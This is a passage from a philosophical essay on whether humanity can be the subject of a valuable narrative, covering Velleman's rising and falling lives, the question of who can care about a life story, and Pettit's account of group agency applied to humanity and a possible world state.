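# Whether Humanity as a Whole Can Be the Subject of a Valuable Narrative

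## What a narrative of humanity is and what could make it valuable

A narrative of humanity is an account of human history as one connected story, in which later events affect the significance of earlier ones. For example, the abolition of slavery changes the significance of generations of failed revolts against it. Philosophers disagree about whether such a story can itself have value. Some hold that human history can go better or worse because of how its events are connected, not only because of how well people fare at each point. Others think that only a person's life can have this kind of value, or that nothing can.

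In 1978, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett expressed a hopeful view of humanity's story. He felt that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon" because, as he saw it, it had been "an exciting story that involves some long-term endeavours that aren't yet complete". Knutzen (2023) quotes and builds on this remark in *Unfinished Business*.

Bennett did not think that the happiness of merely possible people gives anyone a reason to create them, so when he called the end of humanity a shame, he can't have meant the loss of happy lives that would never begin. If the end came in three hundred years, it would also cut short no life now under way, so the shame seems to lie in the loss of the story itself. But when a television series stops after one season, the viewers lose out, and human history has no viewers apart from the people in it.

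### Two lives with the same total

The best-known account of how a story can add value concerns a single person. *Well-Being and Time* (Velleman 1991) describes two lives. One rises from deprivation, through struggle and setbacks, to success and a peaceful retirement. The other falls from a blissful childhood and early triumphs, through a disastrous midlife, to a miserable old age. Velleman stipulates that each moment in the rising life matches a moment of equal well-being in the falling one.

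Some made-up numbers help. Divide each life into four periods of equal length and score how well the person fares in each:

- Rising life: 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 = 20
- Falling life: 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 20

If the value of a life is the sum of the well-being in it, these lives are equally good. Velleman thinks that most people would still call the rising life better. He doesn't insist that they are right. His argument requires only that the preference be reasonable, because on the additive view it would be a plain mistake.

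A defender of addition can reply that people never accept the stipulation. They may assume that misery at seventy is worse than misery at seven, in which case the true scores are not mirror images. Velleman doubts this because he thinks that people asked for a reason would say that improvement is better than decline, other things being equal. This is weak evidence, since people often misreport their reasons. He borrows a stronger argument from the philosopher Connie Rosati. On the additive view, early well-being counts permanently toward the total. If each quarter of a life is scored from 0 to 10, someone who scored 8 in the first quarter can't finish below 8, and someone who scored 2 can't finish above 32. Yet nobody concludes from the opening chapters of a biography that the events in them have already limited how good the life could be.

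So far, the preference might be about timing, not narrative. Michael Slote, whose work Velleman takes as his starting point, held that goods count for more when they come late in life. If the four periods are weighted 1, 2, 3 and 4, the rising life scores 60 and the falling one 40, so a weighted sum is enough to produce the popular answer.

Velleman answers with the case of a politician who works for years without success. In one version of his life, he is then elected to high office; in the other, he wins the lottery and retires young. If both versions score 2, 2, 8, 8, such a formula must value them equally, whatever its weights, because it uses only the scores and their order. But the election rewards the years of work and shows that they were a good investment, whereas the lottery win makes them superfluous. If the life with the election is better, its value depends on something other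 than the scores and their order.

Velleman thinks they leave out the meaning that an event gets from its place in the person's story. In his view, later success changes how much the politician's bad first period detracts from the life as a whole, but it does not make those early years any happier. The period still scores 2 after the election. When a later event changes the significance of an earlier one in this way, the two stand in a narrative relation. Narrative value is the value that a life or history has because of how its events relate to one another, beyond the summed value of its moments.

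Another possible explanation is that the politician simply wanted office, and only one version of his life gives him what he wanted. Velleman takes up this worry with a different example. A couple endure ten bad years of marriage. In one life the marriage matures into happiness, and in another it ends in divorce, followed at once by a happy second marriage. The life with the divorce might be worse only because the desire to make the first marriage work goes unfulfilled. So Velleman adds an equally strong desire, held throughout the ten years but never acted on, to start afresh with someone else. Each ending then fulfils one desire and frustrates the other. He still prefers the ending in which the effort pays off, and concludes that what matters is the story of effort rewarded. He reports this preference as his own inclination, so the case will do little to persuade a reader who doesn't share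 it.

Velleman adds that by calling the rising life a better life story, he means that it is the story of a better life, not that it is better to hear. A fall from riches to ruin can hold an audience's attention even though no parent would wish it on a child. This distinction also matters for history. Bennett's word "exciting" describes a story's effect on its audience. A history full of plagues, world wars and narrow escapes from nuclear war is more exciting than one of steady peace, but it does not follow that it is a better history to have had. If humanity's story has narrative value, human history must be better because of how its events bear on one another, whether or not it makes good reading.

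### Four senses of "subject"

It is hard to say whether humanity can be the subject of a valuable narrative, partly because "subject" can mean any of four things: the topic, which the story is about; the protagonist, who acts in it; the author, who shapes it; or the beneficiary, for whom it is good.

In an ordinary life, one person fills all four roles, so they are easy to confuse. A nurse who decides at thirty to retrain as a doctor, and succeeds, is the topic of her story, acts in it, shapes it and benefits from it. In other stories, the topic or protagonist does not fill every role. A history of the Thames has the river as its topic, but the river has no goals, and no flood is good or bad for it. A boy king whose regents make every decision may be the protagonist of his reign and even its beneficiary, but he is hardly its author. Velleman does not need to separate the roles, because when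 he writes that something is good for a person "as protagonist of an ongoing life", the protagonist and the beneficiary are the same human being.

Humanity can plainly be the topic of a narrative, since that only requires someone to tell its story. Knutzen does so in a few lines. Humans lived in small bands of hunters and gatherers for most of the species' roughly 300,000 years. Farming began about 12,000 years ago and advanced urban life about 5,000 years ago. The scientific and industrial revolutions came only a couple of hundred years ago, and scientists decoded the human genome about two decades ago.

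A narrative like this can easily shift from treating humanity as its topic to treating it as its protagonist. "Our species decoded its own genome" grammatically presents the species as an agent, although only a tiny fraction of its members did the work. A reviewer of Knutzen's paper raised a similar worry, asking whose business is unfinished, given that science has historically been limited to privileged classes in a few cultures. Knutzen answered that "humanity's business" is a convenient placeholder for all human business of the right kind. That is a fair account of the phrase, but it leaves open whether humanity as a whole ever does anything.

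The dispute concerns the other three roles. Does humanity act, or do only people and their institutions act? Does it shape its own history, or does that history result from billions of separate decisions? Can anything be good for humanity, as opposed to good for its members? A philosopher need not give the same answer to all three questions, and could think that humanity can act through a world government but deny that it has any welfare of its own.

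### What "humanity" refers to

Philosophers also mean different things by "humanity". Finneron-Burns (2024) distinguishes several of these meanings in *‘Humanity’* and finds that many philosophers include their reasons for valuing humanity in their definition of it.

In the dictionary sense, humanity is all living human beings. On that definition, humanity ends when the last member of *Homo sapiens* dies. Finneron-Burns tests the definition against imagined catastrophes. In one, a single man and woman survive with no prospect of rebuilding the population. In another, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason, and in a third, every human being leads a wretched life. Human beings still exist in all of these worlds, yet she thinks it plausible that humanity has ended in each.

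Other writers treat humanity as something like a corporate entity that persists as its members come and go. Finneron-Burns finds this view in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, where human cooperation forms "something greater than ourselves". She also cites a thought experiment by Johann Frick in which each generation starts from scratch, unaware that any earlier one existed. Frick concludes that the species survives but much of what people mean by "humanity" does not. This matters for narrative because, if one of these generations happened to achieve what an earlier one had struggled for, the struggle would have contributed nothing to the success. The two would be related roughly as the politician's years of toil are to the lottery win.

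Another option is to identify humanity with the human abilities to reason, make art and science, and respond to moral considerations. Nick Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, and Ord would extend the term to any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to. Humanity in this sense could outlast every human being, for example as minds running on computers. Finneron-Burns resists that result. Her definition requires human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so humanity ends if machines replace people, even if the machines can do everything people can. Drawing on Bernard Williams, she argues that it matters to human beings that humans do these things, even if it makes no difference to the cosmos which species does them.

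For a question about narrative, the most useful sense of "humanity" is all human beings, past, present and future, taken together. If humanity were only the people alive at one moment, its story would leave out all earlier generations. A definition that requires flourishing implies, strangely, that if the last thousand years of human life were wretched, they would come after humanity's story had ended rather than give it a bad ending. Starting with a corporate entity would assume much of what is in dispute. The drawback of the inclusive sense is that a collection whose members mostly never meet, and many of whom do not yet exist, looks very little like a person.

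### Good for someone, or simply good

The earlier numbers can also represent the total well-being of everyone alive in each of four centuries. One history runs 2, 4, 6, 8 and the other runs 8, 6, 4, 2, so their sums are equal. If the rising history is better, for whom is it better? People in its last century fare well and people in its first century fare badly, while the reverse is true in the falling history.

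Velleman considers the same puzzle about a single person, asking how rearranging benefits can help someone without adding any. He answers that a person has two sets of interests, in being well off at particular moments and in having a good life, and that neither reduces to the other. The shape of a life serves the interest in having a good life. He compares this to justice. Some people think that a fairer distribution of the same benefits makes a society better even though total welfare stays constant. On their view, the extra value is a social value, distinct from total individual welfare.

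The value of a narrative of humanity could be a personal good or an impersonal value. Personal good, also called "welfare" or "well-being", is what is good for a particular subject. The subject need not be a human individual, so humanity could have a personal good too if it had interests. Impersonal value is value that a state of affairs or a history has without being good for anyone in particular.

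If the rising history is better in the way that the rising life is, then humanity must have an interest in its history as a whole. Velleman holds that nothing can be good in itself for a creature that lacks the capacity to care about it, and it is far from obvious that humanity can care about its history as a whole. The rising history might instead be better in the way that a fairer distribution is. Humanity would then not need a mind or a will, but someone would have to explain why the shape of history should matter when no one is better off for it.

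Several philosophers think there is no good explanation. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that from an impersonal point of view it does not matter exactly when humanity disappears. People reasonably want successors who will think about them and their work, but Lenman considers this a local and personal concern that does not depend on a grand narrative of human existence. Bennett might not have objected, since according to Knutzen he ultimately regarded his own stand as a matter of personal preference.

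*Why Prevent Human Extinction?* (2024) raises a different objection to any view that adds some further value to the welfare of future lives. It argues that the added value will conflict with welfare and that there is no plausible way to settle the conflict. For example, if the falling toy history ran 9, 7, 5, 3, it would contain 24 units of well-being to the rising history's 20. Would the rising history still be better? Anyone who believes in narrative value has to say how much well-being a good shape is worth, or explain why there is no exchange rate.

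The answers bear on how to judge an AI-authored future, in which the main decisions and achievements come from AI systems. Finneron-Burns considers machines that replace human beings, whereas in this future human beings survive and live well but no longer shape what happens. Suppose that an AI system cures a disease after generations of doctors have failed to. If the cure builds on the doctors' work, it may redeem their efforts, much as the election redeems the politician's. If it does not, it looks more like the lottery win. The patients recover in both cases, so whether the second involves any loss depends on whether human history can have narrative value at all.

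## The view that only a subject able to care about its whole life can have a valuable story

Near the end of *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman asks what a creature must be like for the order of its good and bad moments to matter to it, and he concludes that a cow doesn't qualify. He doesn't discuss humanity, but if a cow, which has a mind, cannot have a good life story, it is hard to see how humanity could, since humanity seems to have no mind.

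### The cow argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A cow cannot conceive of itself as persisting through time, so it cannot conceive of itself as enjoying one benefit now and another later.
2. A cow cannot care about what it cannot conceive.
3. Nothing is intrinsically good for a subject that lacks the bare capacity to care about it.
4. Therefore, no sequence of moments is intrinsically better for a cow than any other.

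Velleman simply assumes the first premise. If cows turn out to have a richer sense of time, he could make the same argument about a simpler animal. The argument depends mainly on the third premise, which is more modest than it looks. It concerns only intrinsic goods, so a vaccine can still be good for a cow that has no idea what a vaccine is. Velleman also doesn't require the subject actually to care, only to have the "equipment" to care under some conditions. A man who has never thought about how his life is going still has that equipment, so his life can go well or badly for him.

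Velleman concludes not only that a cow's life lacks narrative value, but also that its good moments have no total, because they are "unavailable for addition". When a person's life runs 2, 4, 6, 8, there is a total of 20, though the relations between its events may make the life better or worse than that total suggests. Kauppinen (2014), in *The Narrative Calculus*, takes the more moderate view that a dog's satisfactions add up but their order makes no difference. He sees no reason to think that an unhappy puppyhood followed by a joyous adulthood is better for a dog than the reverse, provided that both lives contain the same sum of satisfactions.

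The third premise rests on a view about what "good for" means. Velleman holds that what is good for a creature depends on that creature's point of view, so he also asks whether a given point of view really has a subject. He gives no independent authority to a purely financial perspective on life, which a person can take but doesn't have to. The perspectives of the moment and of a whole life do count, because people can't help living from moment to moment and can't help being creatures with a whole life to lead.

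### Humanity in place of the cow

Here is the same argument with humanity in the cow's place:

1. Humanity cannot conceive of itself as persisting through time.
2. Humanity cannot care about what it cannot conceive, so it cannot care about its history as a whole.
3. Nothing is intrinsically good for a subject that lacks the bare capacity to care about it.
4. Therefore, no course of history is intrinsically better for humanity than any other.

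A person can care about humanity's story without humanity being able to care about it, just as a forester can care about the whole history of an oak wood without giving the wood any capacity to care. Bennett thought of humanity as persisting, as people often do, and he cared how its story would continue, but this doesn't show that humanity itself can care.

Bennett is a member of humanity, whereas the forester is not a tree, but a member's wish is not necessarily the group's. If one violinist wants her orchestra to be playing in a hundred years, it doesn't follow that the orchestra wants this, since all the other players may want to disband. Even if all eighty players want it to continue, "the orchestra wants to continue" may just be a short way to report eighty separate wishes. For the wish to be the orchestra's own, the orchestra would presumably need some way of forming aims and acting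 on them. Whether humanity has or could have one is a question about group agency.

Velleman's demand for a subject leads to the same result. People can adopt the perspective of human history as a whole, as readers of a world history do for an hour or two. But like the financial perspective, it is one that individuals adopt temporarily and nobody holds permanently. It can give humanity a good of its own only if humanity itself occupies it.

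A cow can care about how it is faring now, so it can be well or badly off at a particular time. But if humanity cannot care about anything, the third premise implies that it cannot be well or badly off even at a particular time. A score of 8 for a century would then measure only how well the people alive in that century fare.

The phrase "under some conditions or other" may allow humanity to qualify. Velleman argues that a cow does not, because it could care about its whole life only under conditions that turned it into something other than a cow. Humanity may be different. If people founded institutions through which the species could deliberate about its future, they would not turn humanity into something else, at least if humanity is simply all human beings taken together. Humanity might then acquire a good that no cow can have. But Bronze Age farmers belong to humanity in this sense and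 would have no part in such institutions, so it is unclear why the institutions' concern for history should count as the concern of the whole.

### Is the premise about caring true?

Suppose a vet can give a cow an injection that causes a day of pain but prevents thirty days of equally severe pain next month. Nearly everyone would say the injection is good for the cow. Velleman can say that it is bad for the cow today and makes the cow better off on each of those thirty days, but he also has to say, implausibly, that there is no further fact about whether the cow is better off overall.

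Velleman rejects a weaker premise that would avoid the problem, namely that something can be good for a creature that can't care about it, provided that it consists of smaller goods the creature can care about. To combine a cow's moments, someone has to decide how much two good moments are worth compared with one, and nothing in the cow's outlook settles this. Even adding the moments together requires assuming that the second good moment is worth exactly as much as the first.

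That is a fair objection to any exact total, but the vet only needs to judge that thirty days of pain are worse than one. This is true whether the thirtieth day counts as much as the first or only half as much.

The word "moment" is also a problem because, as Schechtman (2022) notes in *The View from everywhere*, a literal moment is too short for any robust form of well-being. A cow needs several seconds to enjoy a mouthful of grass, and those seconds already form a short sequence. If the cow can care about them, it is unclear when a sequence becomes too long for it to care about. Kauppinen reports a related objection from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who sees no fundamental difference between life at a moment and life over a longer period. McMahan uses this against Velleman's claim that later events can change the value of a period but not of a moment. It also makes the line between what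 a cow can and can't care about look less sharp.

These objections support the cow's case more strongly than humanity's. They suggest that a creature's pains can add up even if it cannot consider them together. But the same cow feels all thirty days of pain, while nobody lives through all the centuries of human history.

Someone might drop the third premise and say that things can be good for what has no capacity to care, as health seems good for an oak. But that makes it harder to explain why floods aren't bad for the Thames. Perhaps living things have a natural way of flourishing and rivers don't. A defender of humanity's personal good would then have to say what it is for humanity, as distinct from human beings, to flourish. Even this wouldn't establish narrative value. An oak that thrives for a century and then sickens for a century does not seem to have had a worse story than one that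 sickens first and then thrives.

### Quests, self-narration and plans

Other philosophers also connect narrative to a subject with demanding capacities, though they disagree about which ones. Alasdair MacIntyre argues in *After Virtue* that people make sense of what someone is doing by placing it within a history (long extract in JAGL (2020), *Enacted Narratives, Intelligibility and Narrative Embedding*). On his view, a whole life has unity if it is a quest. *Life's journeys* (Mela, 2024) explains that the seeker does not fully know what he is looking for and learns more about it on the way, but must start with some conception of the good. The quest can fail through frustration or distraction. MacIntyre therefore requires a subject who acts on intentions and can answer for what he has done.

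MacIntyre doesn't require the subject to be in control. People, he writes, are "never more (and sometimes less) than the co-authors" of their own stories. They enter a stage they did not design, and each is the main character in one drama and a minor character in many others. The fact that nobody planned human history therefore doesn't rule out humanity as an author, since nobody entirely plans a life either. But a co-author needs other authors, and it is not clear who humanity's would be. Individual people write human history together, each limiting what the others can do, but that doesn't make humanity as a whole an author too.

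MacIntyre is nonetheless open to stories about collectives. He asks what genre the history of the Soviet Communist Party belongs to, just as he asks whether the life of Thomas Becket was a tragedy. He also points out that real narratives contain others, as the history of the United States contains that of the Confederacy. One could keep moving to wider narratives until reaching the story of humanity. That story would not have to be a quest, though, because a quest needs a seeker, and people have sought different things, including salvation, profit, national glory and a quiet life, often at one another's expense. According to Mela, MacIntyre held in his later work that human beings have a final end by nature. That gives each person something to seek, but it does not follow that the species as a whole seeks it.

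Schechtman mainly asks what makes someone a self, not what makes a life good. In *The Constitution of Selves*, Schechtman (2018, first published 1996) observes that an amnesia victim and a confused adolescent mean different things when they ask "Who am I?" The amnesiac wants to know which past is his, while the adolescent already knows that and wants to know what sort of person she is. Schechtman answers the adolescent's question by saying that people constitute themselves as selves by understanding their lives as stories.

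In the niin & näin interview *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, she explains that most of this self-narration is implicit. She answers the interviewer's questions as a philosopher at a certain stage of her career, without having to recite that career to herself. The story also has to fit the basic facts and make sense to other people, so sincerely telling a story in which you won at Austerlitz does not make you Napoleon.

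It sounds natural to ask the adolescent's question about humanity, and people answer it with stories of progress, decline or redemption. Some of these stories may well fit the facts, but particular people tell them, rather than humanity as a whole, and the stories are incompatible. Schechtman's requirement that a story make sense to others raises a further difficulty because, as far as anyone knows, humanity has no equivalent of the neighbours to whom a nation may have to explain itself.

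Kauppinen does without self-narration. On his view it is good for a person that the events of a life stand in the right relations, whether or not anyone ever tells the story. Narrative value measures how people fare as "temporally extended planning agents vulnerable to fate". Such an agent adopts long-range goals, makes plans and risks failure. He proposes a rough formula:

narrative value of an event = its contribution to the agent's goals × the value of those goals × the degree to which the agent deserves success

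Suppose, with made-up figures, that a speech by the politician who struggles for years and then wins office contributes 0.5 towards his election, that holding office has a value of 8, and that he deserves success to a degree of 0.9. The speech then has a narrative value of 0.5 × 8 × 0.9 = 3.6. If he never wins and retires on a lottery prize, the same speech scores 0, unless it helps him with some later goal. Kauppinen admits that there is no algorithm for assigning such numbers and offers the formula only as a way to compare options. He adds up the values of the events to get the narrative value of a life. Unlike Velleman, he thinks that later success can change how well someone was faring at the time of the earlier effort, even if the success comes after the person's death.

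That last feature makes the formula useful for long stretches of history, but it does not make humanity the beneficiary. Edward Jenner, who introduced vaccination against smallpox in the 1790s, hoped it would wipe out the disease, and by 1980 it had. Kauppinen can say that this made Jenner's years of work go better for him. He could say the same of humanity only if eradicating smallpox had been humanity's goal and humanity had deserved its success by planning and working for it, but most people alive in 1800 had never heard of vaccination.

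Kauppinen comes closer to discussing a group's story in a footnote about an example from Elizabeth Harman. One gay man lives through a change from exclusion to acceptance, and another lives through the reverse. Neither man does anything to bring the change about, yet the first life seems preferable. Kauppinen speculates that the period the first man lives through is a success story for the gay community as a whole, and that someone who identifies with a group may share in the value of its story. Even here, he is explaining why an individual man's life goes better.

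None of these philosophers groups requirements under memory, intention and self-interpretation, so some entries below are inferences from what they do require.

| Account | Memory | Intention | Self-interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velleman, on having a good life story | Not as such | No, the capacity to care is enough | The ability to think of oneself as lasting through time, but no story |
| MacIntyre, on the unity of a life | Enough to answer for past actions | Yes | Some idea of the good one is seeking, but no constant narration |
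| Schechtman, on being a self in the moral sense | Yes, with room for mistakes | Not a separate requirement | Yes, mostly implicit |
| Kauppinen, on narrative value | Only what planning needs | Yes, including long-range goals | No |

The four philosophers do not all require the same capacities, so pointing out that humanity has no memory or tells no story about itself isn't enough to rule it out on every view. A world government with long-term plans might meet Kauppinen's standard but not Schechtman's, and archives and traditions might supply something like a shared memory. But all four assume that the capacities belong to a single subject. A memory stored in a library, an intention formed by a parliament and a self-interpretation written by a novelist would not meet any of their standards unless something united them.

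### Infants and amnesia

Demanding requirements may also exclude human beings who plainly matter. Velleman holds that death cannot harm a cow, because the cow has no interest in its life as a whole. A three-week-old baby presumably can't conceive of itself as persisting any better than a cow can, so he may have to say the same about the baby.

He could answer that the baby would come to care about its life if it grew up, and that it would still be a human being when it did. This answer includes the baby by broadening "bare capacity" to cover capacities that a creature has yet to develop. It is harder to include humanity in the same way, because babies ordinarily grow into people who care about their lives, while species do not ordinarily develop into subjects. Humanity is more like the baby than the cow in that it might change without becoming something else, but the resemblance is not close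 enough to show that humanity qualifies.

Schechtman has revised her view to make room for such cases. In the niin & näin interview, she distinguishes moral selves, who need narrative capacities, from basic persons, who don't. Infants and people with dementia are basic persons because they take part in human social life. Adults talk and sing to a baby as someone at the start of a life story. So a life can have a narrative shape even when the person living it cannot grasp it. This weakens the case against humanity having a story, since a subject no longer has to narrate its own life to have one. However, a baby has other people to receive it into social life, and it is a single living individual before anyone tells a story about it. It is disputed whether humanity is unified in a comparable way.

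Amnesia is less of a problem for Velleman, whose argument requires a conception of oneself as lasting, not a store of memories. Suppose a chemist loses her memory a week before other scientists confirm the theory she spent thirty years on. She can still care how her life has gone, so on his view the confirmation can make her life better, even if she no longer knows that the theory is hers. Kauppinen would reach the same verdict because the chemist's work promoted a valuable goal and she deserved to succeed. Schechtman, who treats moral selfhood as a matter of degree, would presumably say that the chemist has lost some but not all of what made her a moral self.

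Mackenzie and Poltera (2010) test Schechtman's view against a case of severe mental illness. They argue that a person who can no longer integrate her experience into a coherent story loses agency and suffers as a result, which supports the idea that self-narration matters. But they also find Schechtman's constraints on such stories too restrictive. Relaxing the constraints would admit people whose stories are broken or confused, but would not obviously admit humanity, because the story would still have to belong to someone.

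### Value that is not good for anyone

Velleman's argument, even if sound, concerns only personal good. In *Well-Being and Time* he defines the value of a life as how well it goes for the person living it, not whether it is morally admirable, beautiful or significant. He also distinguishes what is good for a creature from what is good from the universe's point of view, and holds that neither kind of value corrects the other. So he can hold that no sequence of moments is better for a cow than another and still allow that some sequences are better in some other way.

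Likewise, even if no course of history is better for humanity than any other, it doesn't follow that human history has no narrative value. That conclusion also requires the premise that nothing can be better unless it is better for someone. Velleman gives no argument for this premise, and it is hard to reconcile with his own comparison with justice, because people who value a fairer distribution don't suppose that the society has to be able to care about it.

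His argument, however, weakens the evidence for impersonal narrative value. The examples of the politician and the troubled marriage are persuasive largely because readers imagine living these lives or wanting them for someone else. Kauppinen appeals to this directly when he says he would prefer the life of improvement for someone he cares about. That test can't be applied to a history that is better without being better for anyone. Someone who thinks that abolition redeemed the failed slave revolts themselves, and not only the lives of the rebels, needs a different kind of example to support that claim.

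## Whether humanity is a group agent

Some groups seem to have aims that go beyond their members' individual wishes. A company can sue a rival or drop a product that most of its staff would rather keep. If humanity were an agent in the same way, it could be the protagonist of its own history, and perhaps its author, without having a mind like a person's.

### How a group can have a view of its own

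Christian List and Philip Pettit defend the idea of group agents in *Group Agency* (2011). They define an agent in general terms and then ask whether any groups meet the definition, which List restates in *What is it like to be a group agent?* (2015). On this definition, an agent has states that represent its surroundings as being a certain way, which work as beliefs, and states that represent how it would like things to be, which work as desires. It can also act to get what it desires in light of what it believes.

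The definition concerns only how a system functions, so cats and fairly simple robots qualify. A well-organised company can also qualify, but the shoppers who happen to be in a supermarket at noon do not. List also argues for taking group agents literally, because economists' best theories of how firms behave treat firms as agents with beliefs and desires, and he thinks people should, at least provisionally, believe in what their best theories refer to. This argument gives little support to the idea that humanity is an agent. Social scientists usually explain wars, trade and pollution by what states, firms and individuals do, and it is hard to think of a successful theory that treats humanity as a single agent.

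It might seem that a group can acquire beliefs simply by voting. Suppose three governments run a space agency together. They agree to launch a mission against an approaching asteroid if, and only if, the asteroid is dangerous and the mission would work. Then they vote:

| Government | Is the asteroid dangerous? | Would the mission work? | Are both true, so that the agency should launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
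| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each government's answers are consistent. But if the agency adopts the majority's answers, it holds that the asteroid is dangerous, that the mission would work, and that these two things are not both true. No agent can act sensibly on such inconsistent judgements. This is an example of what Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, calls the discursive dilemma. A group that follows the majority on every question can't be sure of keeping its judgements consistent. Roughly the same problem arises for any rule that settles each question only by what the members think about that question.

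Pettit's simplest remedy is a straw vote, in which the members vote on a question and check the result against their earlier votes. If the votes conflict, the members discuss which one to give up. The three governments might decide that the asteroid isn't dangerous after all, or that the mission would fail, or that they should launch. Each of these decisions overrides the majority's view on one of the questions. So what the agency thinks does not follow from what its members think, and Pettit concludes that a group agent has to form its own views as it goes along. If no member will change position, the group fails as an agent and may have to dissolve.

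Even a perfect poll of everyone alive would not reveal what humanity believes. Majorities might say that global warming must stop, that stopping it requires more expensive fuel, and that fuel must not get more expensive, even if every respondent's own answers were consistent. To have a view on the matter, humanity would need some way to notice the conflict and resolve it.

### Pettit's five elements applied to humanity

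On Pettit's account, a group agent must not only be consistent but also pursue its goals flexibly, and its members must go along with what it asks of them. The members must also authorise a voice to speak for it, and they usually have to construct this voice themselves. A group that meets these conditions can also make commitments.

Pettit explains flexibility with the example of people on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together, but they are not a group agent. If the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff instead, nothing about the group as such would have determined its response, and one could only guess what plan those particular people would have come up with. A lifeboat service differs because it has procedures for many emergencies, including ones its present crew has never faced.

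During the campaign to eradicate smallpox, the World Health Organization (WHO) came to rely less on vaccinating whole populations and more on tracing outbreaks and vaccinating the people around them. This flexible pursuit of a goal was the WHO's, though it may look like humanity's own. If the vaccine had stopped working, the WHO's procedures would have helped to determine what the organization did next. Working out what humanity would have done would require asking what various governments, laboratories and charities would have done.

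Members must also play their parts intentionally, though not necessarily willingly. In Pettit's example, a worker who takes a job to avoid starving still belongs to the group agent if he foresees that his work contributes to what the company does. Much of what people do for humanity lacks even this minimal intention. Parents who teach a child to talk help preserve a language, but few of them have that in mind.

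The United Nations doesn't make humanity a group agent, because its members are states. Citizens go along with their states, and the states go along with the UN, up to a point. But it would be a stretch to say that a taxpayer who has never thought about the UN is intentionally playing a part in it.

Pettit takes the idea of an authorised voice from Thomas Hobbes. When an authorised spokesperson says that a group intends something, her statement creates that intention, because the members have accepted that they will act accordingly. In 1977 Kurt Waldheim, then the UN Secretary-General, recorded a greeting for the Voyager space probes "on behalf of the people of our planet". If he had added that humanity intended to visit whoever found the recording, his saying so would not have made it true. The UN Security Council has more authority, since member states have agreed to carry out its decisions.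 But it deals with peace and security, and any of its five permanent members can veto substantive decisions.

Since few groups want a dictator and majority voting can produce contradictions, most groups need a procedure that catches inconsistencies. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change contains part of such a procedure. Governments adopted the shared goal of keeping warming well below 2°C, but each sets its own emissions target. Every five years they review their collective progress, and in 2023 they concluded that they were not on track. A group using Pettit's straw vote would then have to revise the goal or the targets. The Paris Agreement instead lets each government decide whether to change its own target, so the conflict can persist.

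Pettit's account of commitment begins with two excuses people give for not acting as they said they would: that they misread their own minds, or that they changed them. Someone who avows an intention gives up the first excuse, and someone who pledges gives up both. A group with an authoritative voice can do either, because its words settle what it intends and it can see the benefit of being reliable. Climate treaties contain pledges of a sort, but individual states make them and can withdraw. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

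Humanity's lack of neighbours matters less on Pettit's view than on Schechtman's, because Pettit allows that a group can make pledges to its own members. Humanity could promise future people a habitable planet if it had a voice. Existing institutions partly provide one for particular purposes and may well be group agents themselves, but none of them makes humanity a group agent.

### Would a world state be enough?

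Pettit counts existing states as group agents, so a world state would presumably be one too. It could have a constitution, courts to catch contradictions in its laws, and officials whose statements settled what it intended. Since members can take part unwillingly, even an oppressive world state could be a group agent. It is less clear whether a world run by a single dictator would be one. Pettit points out that one could describe such a case as an individual agent who has got other people to pursue his desires, in which case the story would be the dictator's rather than humanity's.

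A more basic difficulty is that most people who have lived so far are dead. Ord estimates that about a hundred billion people lived before the present generation, compared with nearly eight billion alive in 2020. A world state founded today would therefore leave out more than nine in ten of the people who have lived so far, because the dead can't vote, object or go along with anything.

Unborn people are in a somewhat better position. Pettit allows a group's members to be founders or latecomers, so people born under the state could take part later. But they could not take part in decisions made before their birth, including whether they would be born. Representatives could speak for them, as adults speak for babies, but these would be living people using their own judgement.

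A state can outlive its members because later officials inherit the results of its earlier procedures. The French government, for example, still honours treaties that long-dead ministers signed. But Bronze Age farmers took part in no procedure that a world state could inherit. They would be more like the English settlers who founded Jamestown in 1607, whose story is part of American history even though the United States did not found Jamestown. A world state could likewise have the whole human past as its prehistory and still be the protagonist only from its founding onwards.

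Better technology would not change this. AI systems might help billions of people deliberate and find contradictions in their decisions, but only people alive at the time could take part. Their ancestors would still have no say in what "we" decide, even though the living can say "we" of them, as members of what the philosopher David Carr calls a plural subject.

### Ord's comparison with companies and countries

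The standard so far may have been too high. In *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, Ord (2020) asks readers to adopt the perspective of humanity, including the dead and the unborn. He compares humanity to an adolescent, growing quickly in strength and careless about risk. In *The Precipice*, he treats humanity as a group agent whose character can be prudent or imprudent.

Ord admits that "humanity is not a coherent agent", since people disagree deeply, compete with one another, and struggle to act together even when they obviously must. But he argues that the same is true of all collective agents, and that people still talk about a company's interests or a country's priorities.

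He is right that a group agent can be divided. Carol Rovane, another philosopher of agency, holds that a group agent exists once there is a commitment to making its beliefs and preferences fit together, even if they don't yet. A board of directors may be split over a merger, but if it votes six to five in favour, the company merges and the five who lost have to work with the result. Humanity differs from a company because it has no such way of settling disagreements, not because it has more of them.

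Ord's appeal to ordinary speech is also weaker than it looks. Somalia had no functioning central government for much of the 1990s, but people still spoke of Somalia's interests. They may have meant the interests of Somalis, or of a state they hoped to see restored. Either way, they didn't have to think that Somalia was making decisions at the time. People can speak of humanity's interests in the same way.

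The comparison with an adolescent raises a similar problem. A reckless teenager who takes a bend too fast chooses to do so and could choose to slow down. When humanity risks nuclear war, each government may be acting cautiously by its own standards while the danger comes from how their choices interact. Calling humanity reckless may then suggest a character flaw that no one has.

Ord's practical aim, however, is only to ask what people could accomplish if they acted together and what responsibilities they bear collectively. Neither question obviously requires humanity to be an agent already, but it is less clear whether both make sense without that assumption.

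### What humanity can do and what it ought to do

Collins argues in *Abilities and Obligations* that humanity has abilities but no obligations. Most philosophers who think large unorganised groups have abilities think they have obligations too.

Collins's case for abilities begins with outcomes that no individual can bring about. Suppose thousands of walkers wear a path through a forest over many years without any plan. No single walker could have cleared it, and the plants did not grow that way by chance. Collins thinks it explains more to say that the walkers as a group were able to clear it. Their contributions had to be related in the right way, since the plants would have grown back if the walks had been too far apart in time, but different walkers could have done the same job.

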